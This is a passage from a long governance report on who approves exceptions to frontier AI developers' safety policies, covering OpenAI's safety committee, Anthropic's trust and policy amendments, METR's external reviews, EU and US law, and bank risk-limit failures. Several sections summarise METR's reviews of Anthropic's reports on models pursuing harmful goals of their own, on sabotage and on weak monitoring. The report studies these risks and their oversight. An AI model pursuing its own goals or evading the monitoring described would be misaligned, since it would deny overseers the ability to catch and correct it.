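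OpenAI also planned a new, integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launches, and promised that the committee would approve it. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published seven months later, the chief executive or a delegate decides on amendments. The two statements may refer to different documents, or the committee may have approved the first edition and left later changes to management. Either way, the rules that now govern launches do not include the committee's clearest approval right from 2024.

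The committee's legal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the restructuring, agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. The committee remains part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

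The committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds permit is valuable because it guards against executives interpreting the policy in their own favour. If executives conclude that a launch to paying subscribers is not a "general release", the committee can still find the launch unsafe and halt it without disputing the definition. The conditions also make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly, because two public officials negotiated them.

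There is no public record of the committee delaying a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a launch, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI credited its researchers with the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra that Beaumont reported, though the committee may have helped privately. Executives may also postpone a launch because they expect directors to object, so a committee with no recorded refusals could still be effective.

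Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's committee ever objects. For every major launch, OpenAI could publish the dates when the committee received the safety results and when the model came out, without revealing confidential discussions. If the gap was usually a few hours, the committee's power to delay launches would not mean much.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic put its safeguard one level above its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not investors, elects a majority of the directors. In 2023 the first five trustees were the heads of the RAND Corporation, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the charity Evidence Action, the Alignment Research Center and Effective Ventures US. They served one-year terms, and the trustees choose their own successors.

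Anthropic's trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. At one point it had only three members, none with technical expertise in AI, and had appointed one director when critics calculated that it could have chosen three of the five. When the trust leaves board seats unfilled, it gives up much of its influence over exceptions, because under Anthropic's policy it acts mostly through the directors it elects.

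On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026), the trust will continue to elect a majority of the board, and trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven co-founders through a joint company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders keep that vote even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the joint company.

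Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control. This has a clear advantage for safety, because a fund that bought shares at the offering and wants faster launches cannot vote out the directors who refused an exception. The founders cannot replace the trust's majority through an ordinary election either, and they would have less to gain from a rushed launch after giving away most of their equity.

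But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of those founders. If the trust's directors refused him an exception, they would be refusing a member of the group that holds a majority of the remaining votes. Those votes might not cover the exception itself, but the directors would need the founders' cooperation on many other matters. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of investors could change it. Directors who rely on the trust for their independence should know who can change it now and whether the trustees can refuse.

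After the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, noted that even directors elected by the trust owe duties to shareholders, and he was confident that Anthropic would not see a similar crisis. Some critics took this to mean that the board could not dismiss a chief executive if doing so would badly hurt profits. They thought this was probably wrong in law, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. Refusing one exception for three weeks would be far easier to defend in court than dismissing a founder, because it would cost shareholders much less and the directors could point to a published safety policy that required the missing test.

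Legal control does not guarantee that a board's decisions will hold. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they gave way because employees and investors would not accept his dismissal. Anthropic's trust protects directors from shareholders' votes, but like any voting structure, it cannot stop engineers from leaving.

### The insider-threat amendment of May 2025

The Anthropic board's strongest formal power over the company's safety policy is its right to approve amendments. Two of these amendments show how a board with that right can still let a requirement weaken just when it starts to matter.

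The amendment that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard took effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

Suppose an engineer has permission to work on the systems that hold the weights, and a criminal group offers her a few million dollars for a copy. The earlier wording required the company to defend against her unless she was a highly sophisticated insider whom a state had compromised. If she was skilled enough to count as sophisticated, the new wording did not require defences that would stop her.

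There is a reasonable case for the change. It is very hard to stop a skilled person from misusing access she needs for her job, and strict controls can slow down everyone else, including safety researchers. A company might sensibly concentrate on outside hackers first. The directors may have heard this argument and found it convincing.

The timing of the change raises a concern, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement about a week before releasing a model under ASL-3. The requirement had placed little burden on the company while no model needed that standard. If Anthropic could not have met the old wording by 22 May, the amendment acted as a permanent waiver. If it could have, the change was not urgent, and the board could have applied it only to later models. Outsiders do not know which was true, or whether anyone told the directors that a launch was days away.

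The power to reverse an exception is almost useless for security requirements. If an insider copies a model's weights in June, restoring the old standard in July protects only the next model. The directors have to decide before the model is worth stealing, or at least before the company removes a layer of protection.

A developer could prevent teams from using policy amendments in place of waivers by adopting a rule that amendments do not apply to any model already in its final tests. The directors could still correct a bad requirement at any time, but a team with a launch date would have to ask openly for a waiver for its model.

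### The end of the implied pause commitment

The February 2026 rewrite, which removed the implied promise to pause if risks were unacceptable, was a far bigger decision. Williams and Freund reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that dropping this promise was its biggest change.

Karnofsky defended it mainly on practical grounds. Anthropic had found the existing ASL-3 protections very laborious to develop and implement. He argued that no one could currently meet some higher standards, such as the RAND Corporation's Security Level 5. Regulation strong enough to bind every developer looked unlikely. On this view, a developer that promised to pause alone would either drop the promise when the time came or lose the lead to less careful rivals.

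Williams and Freund found much of this persuasive. They wrote that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third option and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

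Williams and Freund also had serious criticisms, several of which concern the effects of a promise that nobody fully believes. Breaking a public commitment to pause would have brought heavy scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. Keeping it would have required a real sacrifice, so other companies and governments would have had reason to believe the danger was serious. They doubted that Anthropic would face the same reaction if it now published a report that found the risk unacceptably high and went ahead anyway. They expected the change to make releases with unacceptable risks more likely, although they had already thought a real pause improbable.

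The rewrite also lowered the safeguards Anthropic starts from. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did less. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by the most capable states moved from Anthropic's own requirements to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. As a result, someone now has to propose each increase in safeguards, whereas before someone had to propose each reduction and get the board to approve it.

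Williams and Freund also reported a loss of trust. Many people had read the old commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other developers had copied Anthropic's policy and might now copy the retreat without the new reports that came with it. And if the real obstacle was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation.

This was probably the most consequential safety policy exception that any AI developer's board has had the power to refuse. It applied to every future model. The trust had no vote on it, even though it existed largely to represent the public in such decisions.

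The directors also received the proposal from people close to management. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother is the chief executive. These ties don't justify dismissing his arguments, which two outside researchers largely accepted after starting out opposed, but they do give directors a reason to want the opposing case from someone without such ties. They could have asked a critic to write it, paid for the work themselves, and published both papers with the decision.

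Such a process might well have led to the same vote. Its main benefit would have been to test whether Anthropic could keep more of its promise. For instance, the company might have kept a commitment to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, while it sought agreement from rivals. A limited pause would have addressed part of Karnofsky's worry about falling behind and kept some of the signal that Williams and Freund valued.

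### Board approval above a capability level

Williams and Freund proposed that Anthropic require its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would cost relatively little and make the company meaningfully more accountable.

Anthropic's existing rule on marginal risk arguments depends on how executives justify a launch. A rule based on capability would depend mostly on test results, which are harder to rephrase. It would also catch favourable readings of the policy, because directors would see every launch of a sufficiently dangerous model, even when nobody thought an exception was necessary. Executives could still argue that a model fell just below the line. The company could make this harder by setting the line low enough that hard cases clearly fall above it, and by sending the board any result that testers call uncertain.

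The proposal would slow decisions, since a full board might need a week to assemble and read the evidence. The board would also receive the request after the company had spent heavily on the model, when directors may feel that it would be impolite to refuse. They would be in a stronger position if the company asked them months earlier to agree on which tests must finish before launch. They would then vote on whether the company had met those conditions.

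At the company with the Thursday launch, the directors would then have approved the list of languages in the spring. When the request to launch without most of them arrived on Monday, the directors could see, without learning how the filter works, that the team was asking to change the terms. Two outside directors, authorized by the rest of the board and able to contact the testers directly, could answer the request by Wednesday.

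## Approval by outside reviewers and governments

Every approver considered so far, from the tester to the independent director, holds a position within the company. Outside bodies differ widely in what they can do. A research group might read the Thursday proposal and publish its opinion that staff readers will catch less than the filter would. An auditor might check whether the company followed its own procedure and certify the result. A government agency might forbid the launch. Only the agency has an approval right, because the company can ignore the research group and the auditor will usually arrive after the launch.

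Developers' own policies almost always give outsiders an advisory role. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts, for example to help the Safety Advisory Group judge a proposed deployment, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic promises an outside certification review roughly once a year. Neither company's policy lets an outsider block a launch.

Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It recommends this for the whole industry but has not adopted it on its own.

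### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the public version is significantly redacted and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one Anthropic judges to be past its threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. Before that change, Williams and Freund called the conditions narrow and thought Anthropic would in the meantime be "grading its own homework".

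The redaction condition makes some sense, since any researcher can review a report published in full. The capability condition is harder to defend. The Thursday model is dangerous in biology but cannot automate research, so even a heavily redacted report on it would not need outside review unless the trust asked for it.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.

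Outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report when the reviewers receive it. The comments can arrive up to 37 days after the directors learn of the decision. Anthropic aims to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report. This would help most when the company relies on a marginal risk argument, because the board and the trust must vote in those cases.

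The best part of the procedure is that reviewers can publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential information. They also assess the redactions and whether any of their disagreements with Anthropic depend on text the public can't see. But the policy has no rule on what Anthropic must do if a reviewer concludes that the risk is too high.

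### METR's reviews in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in 2026, although the company's safety policy does not seem to have required it. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

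METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field since its release. A reviewer who had to answer before the launch could not have relied on that lack of reports.

METR's comments seem to improve what Anthropic publishes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a model that was available to customers throughout the review. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version.

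In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models would pursue harmful goals of their own, in a report for METR titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models become more capable.

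This was a fairly light review, which the three reviewers based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but asked for only minor changes and redacted nothing.

Anthropic improved its terms for outside evaluators in 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had "employee-like access". It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

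### Twice as fast

In November, METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which the company can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 9, a year at double the rate is equivalent to multiplying it by 9 × 9, or 81.

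Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the figures behind this judgement. The main analysis used a score that combines many benchmarks and produced an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These estimates cannot settle whether progress has doubled, so under the policy someone at Anthropic has to make that judgement.

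The public also saw a more confident version of Anthropic's judgement than METR did. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

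Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

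Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reported that he defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to speed up. The worry is fair because a less careful rival could use the same methods. But McCandlish is also one of the two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, so he was defending limits on how well outsiders could check his own decision.

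No decision at Anthropic formally depended on METR's answer. The August report covered models that the company was already using on 15 July, and METR published its review 113 days later. A finding that the risk was high could still have influenced the company, but only if its directors, staff or regulators chose to act on it.

### The threshold Anthropic has now met

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

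It is unclear whether this makes outside review compulsory. An expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. But the policy requires a review when a report covers a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic based its statement largely on models it has not yet built, so it could argue that none of its current models qualifies. However, the policy measures acceleration by the pace of progress, not by the ability of any one model, so the models now speeding up the research seem the obvious ones to count. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides which reading applies.

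If the present models count, the duty should apply to the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, provided that report is significantly redacted. Significant redaction seems likely, given how much Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The policy does not clearly require the company to commission a full review of the August report, though the trust could ask for one.

The answer may make little practical difference this winter, because Anthropic already gives METR extensive access voluntarily. It would matter more if their relationship broke down. Anthropic's executives could presumably end a voluntary arrangement themselves, but they would need the board's approval to remove a duty from the policy.

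### Independence without authority

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges thought that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules do not exclude friends or people who share an office building.

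METR also receives access to models, and free use of them, from companies it assesses. Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so some dependence is unavoidable. A developer can hinder a reviewer it dislikes without breaking any rule, by answering questions slowly or declining individual requests.

METR's record is better than this might suggest. Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its two most critical reviews of the August report and before Anthropic gave up its veto. METR called the company's evidence "far from adequate", which a reviewer anxious to please would be very unlikely to do. The criticism that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer, because METR cannot stop a launch even if it publishes a damning report.

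Outside reviewers could also check marginal risk arguments, which no one at a single company can do well. Anthropic's executives may honestly believe that a rival's safeguards are weaker than their own, but they see mostly what the rival publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. METR did not design the pilot to hold developers firmly to account, but a team with access to all four could tell Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust whether a claim about competitors was roughly true, without revealing any company's secrets to another.

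### Certifying compliance

The yearly review in Anthropic's policy covers whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, not "substantive outcomes". If the Thursday company had such a review, the reviewer would check whether its next Risk Report disclosed the missing language tests, but not whether the staff readers were an adequate substitute.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues examined how outsiders could review a company's compliance with its safety framework. They expected reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warned that reviews could add costs, damage the company's reputation, and create security risks by giving outsiders sensitive information. They described options, from minimal to comprehensive, for questions such as who does the review, what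 reviewers can see, how much the public learns, and how the findings affect decisions about development and deployment.

The last of these questions matters most for exceptions. A reviewer has influence if the company only has to publish the findings, but has something close to a right to approve the next model's release if the company must first correct any serious breach.

Compliance reviewers would be especially useful for checking interpretations of the policy that favour the company, which can now stay between an officer and a product team. The company could give a reviewer a list of every waiver, substitute safeguard and disputed interpretation from the past year, and the reviewer could publish the totals and describe the most important cases. An annual review would come too late to stop the Thursday launch, but an officer who knew that an outsider would later read the explanation might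 be more reluctant to decide that paying subscribers are not the general public.

Anthropic has pointed out that there are no well-established organisations for outside review of Risk Reports. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create some by committing to work with them.

### What the law requires

The main frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not require a company to get outside approval before acting on an exception.

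The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing who decides. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They promise to set out in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and to proceed only if it is. They also have to make senior managers responsible for managing the risks, a board or similar body responsible for oversight, and other staff responsible for monitoring the risks and checking that the process works. The Code separates oversight from management, but both remain within the company.

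At OpenAI, the directors of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, carry out this oversight for EU purposes. A parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, so they may find it hard to resist a launch that the parent has approved. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Even when outside evaluators test a model, the developer still decides whether to launch it.

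The European Commission can in effect reverse an exception after a developer grants it, provided the Commission finds out. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

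California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of third parties to assess risks, but the company chooses who approves what. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. So the company launching on Thursday could delete the language requirement on Tuesday and publish the amendment nearly four weeks after launch. It would have to publish a report on the new model by launch day, including how far outside evaluators were involved, but a careful reader might not learn from it that the rule had just changed.

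New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, but it will not have to approve their launches or exceptions to their protocols.

A company can therefore comply with all three laws and let its chief executive alone decide on exceptions. Both states' laws make it riskier to break a published promise, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticising Anthropic for writing a second, weaker framework for its legal duties, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended the second document as necessary for flexibility.

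### The US government as approver

In June 2026 the United States government began to act as an approver of AI models, although no law named it as one. An executive order that month set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

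A developer that has watched the government remove a competitor's best products will probably treat even a polite request as more than a request. The episode also shows that a government, unlike any outside reviewer so far, can stop a release even after customers have started using the model, at least while it runs on the developer's own computers.

Permission came more slowly, and Anthropic's customers were without the two models for 19 days. An advance review of up to 30 days may be reasonable for a new model that could help people attack power grids, but the Thursday company's testers could finish their work before the review ended.

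Governments have classified knowledge that developers and outside reviewers lack. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to obtain dangerous capabilities. Specialists in AI systems are scarce, however, and governments and companies sometimes rely on the same ones. METR, for instance, gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office and also assesses the companies that the office regulates. If METR's tests missed a danger, both the company and the regulator might miss it.

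Government officials don't lose money when a launch is delayed, but they do face political pressure. The same administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August, a federal court in California found that one government measure against the company was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel measure under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute doesn't show that the June withdrawal was political, but Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether it was, and a rival on better terms with the administration might expect an easier review.

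Published criteria would help answer such doubts. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, publish the conditions for granting a waiver. Without published criteria, a developer does not know which tests to finish before it applies, and the public can't tell a careful approval from a favour. Some details of tests for weapons or cyberattacks have to stay secret, but the government could still publish who decides, how long they have, what standard they apply and how a company can appeal.

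### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal | The government's power over a release | Other provisions |
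|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Must approve an advanced model before release | Evaluations by the new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Can block a dangerous model | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
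| Anthropic's draft | Can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Would override some state laws; evaluators would need no licence |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the four described as requiring approval in advance. A developer that wanted to skip a test would have to persuade the regulator, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge to block the model. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's objection that the draft set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. That standard would easily allow the Thursday launch. A small added chance of a terrible attack over three weeks is a serious risk, but few judges would call the attack imminent.

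The case for a high bar is that officials can misuse a power to block, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests. A court hearing gives the company a chance to answer and makes the government give its reasons. Congress could provide much of that protection by letting a regulator refuse first and giving the developer a quick appeal. The safeguard would then stay in place while the court considered the appeal.

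Approval of a release would not automatically cover later exceptions. A regulator might approve a model in March on the understanding that a filter screens every answer, and the company might weaken the filter in May. To prevent this, the approval would have to list the safeguards it depends on and require the company to return before changing them. The list should be short because a regulator, like a board, cannot approve every small adjustment.

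None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until Congress acts, a federal agency that wants to stop an American developer's release will probably have to rely on powers such as export controls, which Congress did not create for deciding whether a developer can delay a safety test by three weeks.

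## How banks approve breaches of risk limits

Banks have decades of experience deciding when staff may exceed an internal risk limit, and some of their worst decisions led to long public investigations. Because the limits were numerical, investigators could often work out how far a bank had exceeded one, for how long, and with whose permission. No comparable record exists of exceptions at AI developers.

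A risk limit is the most risk that a trader, a trading desk or a whole bank may take on. Many limits use value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much the bank could lose on a bad day. If a desk's one-day VaR is $10 million at 95% confidence, its model predicts a bigger loss on only one trading day in twenty. If the desk's limit is also $10 million and its VaR rises to $11 million, the desk is in breach even if it hasn't lost any money.

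A trading desk can breach a risk limit because it bought too much, or because the market became more volatile while the traders did nothing. An AI developer can also breach a requirement without doing anything new, if a model already on sale turns out to be more capable than its tests showed.

Procedures vary, but a trading desk that exceeds its limit typically reports the breach to its risk officer within a day. It then sells enough to get back under the limit or asks for a temporary increase. The risk officer can usually grant a small increase for one desk. A larger one goes to the bank's chief risk officer, and a breach of the limit for the whole bank goes to the chief executive or to the board's risk committee, the directors who oversee how much risk the bank takes. The approval states an amount and an end date. The Thursday team wants the equivalent of a temporary increase for 21 days.

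### The three lines of defence

Banks usually divide risk management among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The first line is the business, whose traders take the risks and have to stay within the limits. The second is the risk function, which sets the limits and challenges the traders. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

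In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, suggested how AI companies could use the model. Research and product teams would form the first line, risk specialists the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett argued that this could reveal risks that nobody was covering, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee executives.

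At the company with the Thursday launch, the product team would run the staff readers, and a separate risk team would decide whether they were an adequate substitute. Some months later, an auditor would pull the request from the files and check that the readers had been in place, had read what they were supposed to, and had stopped when the tests were finished. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures is closest to the auditor's job. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does work from both of the first two lines, carrying out the policy and interpreting it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is nearer to a second line, but it makes recommendations, whereas a bank's risk function would set a limit.

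The three lines define each group's job but not who has the final say when a trader and a risk officer disagree. Banks have lost billions of dollars over such disagreements.

### JPMorgan's limit and its new model

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The positions were so big that rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed how the bank approved breaches of its risk limits in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

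In January the office's VaR rose enough to push the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. John Hogan, the chief risk officer, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an increase to $140 million until the end of the month, which in this report's terms was a waiver. The procedure is hard to fault, because the two most suitable people openly agreed to a small increase that would end within days.

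The office was also waiting for permission to use a new VaR model, which one of its own analysts had developed. The bank approved the model on 30 January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders reducing their positions, and gave them room to add more. Their portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the first quarter. In May the bank found that the model relied on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas, and went back to the old model.

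The new risk model had much the same effect as an AI company amending its policy shortly before a launch, but it looked like a technical improvement, and the office sincerely thought the old model overstated its risks. An AI developer could make a similar change by replacing a capability test that its AI model has just failed. Sometimes the new test really is better, but if it replaces the old one immediately, whoever approves it has in effect granted an exception. A sensible precaution would be to run both tests for a few months and treat the AI model as over the threshold if either test puts it there.

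The Chief Investment Office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. By mid-April it had exceeded one of them, on how much the portfolio would lose if credit became riskier, by more than 1,000%. Staff often responded by criticising the measure. They may have been right about some of the measures, but a director who had seen only the total would have had good reason to ask why there were so many breaches.

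### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares that a bank held. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The lawyers conducted more than 80 interviews, and Credit Suisse published their findings as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

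The bank formally had several layers of protection. Prime Services, the unit that dealt with Archegos, had its own risk team, which the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority described as a first-line function. That team set margins, the deposits that protect the bank if a client cannot pay. A separate Credit Risk Management department, in the second line, set limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. Each team had an analyst for Archegos. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) listed several more units responsible for monitoring such risks, including a Counterparty Oversight Committee.

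The first exception came in 2017. Archegos had bet so heavily on rising prices in one part of its portfolio that the bank's rules required an extra 10% margin. Archegos asked to be excused because its swaps leaned the other way, and the bank agreed on condition that the combined portfolio did not lean more than 75% in either direction. This was a reasonable interim measure, with a numerical limit and weekly monitoring. But Archegos occasionally exceeded 75% over the following years, and each time the bank gave it a grace period, sometimes as long as five months, to get back under the limit. Archegos generally did so, which probably made the next grace period easier to grant.

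In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse for lower margins on its swaps, arguing that another bank charged less. Credit Suisse cut the standard rate from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Its analysts had calculated that total margins would still be almost three times the loss in a severe scenario, given Archegos's holdings at the time. AI developers make an argument similar to Archegos's when they cite their rivals' weaker safeguards.

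Archegos's holdings then changed. The margin on each swap was a fixed number of dollars, so it shrank as a percentage of the position when the shares rose. On a $100 million position, Archegos would deposit $7.5 million. If the shares doubled, the same deposit would cover a $200 million position, and a fall of less than 4% would use it up. At the old average rate, the deposit would have been $20 million, enough to cover a 10% fall from the doubled price.

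Credit Suisse had kept the right to demand more margin if Archegos held too much of any one share. Archegos regularly did, but the bank never used the right. According to the bank's report, the business appears to have had no intention of using it, for fear of alienating the client. Anyone who accepts an interim measure should therefore ask who will have to enforce it. If the Thursday company promises to switch off biology answers whenever the readers fall behind, and the product team controls the switch, enforcement depends on the people who least want to switch the answers off.

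The second line was not much stricter. In November 2019, Credit Risk Management reviewed Archegos after poor performance had cut its net assets by 40%. It recommended keeping the same credit rating and more than doubling one of the limits. A few months later the head of the first-line risk team died, and the bank replaced him with a manager who had spent several years covering Archegos in sales and marketing.

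By mid-July 2020, the bank's potential loss in a stress scenario was more than $600 million, over 240% of the limit. Within a week it was $828 million. Archegos was then over the limit almost every week until it defaulted about eight months later. At one point the risk department, which was supposed to check the business's judgement, asked the business to confirm that it was comfortable with the margins, and the business said it was.

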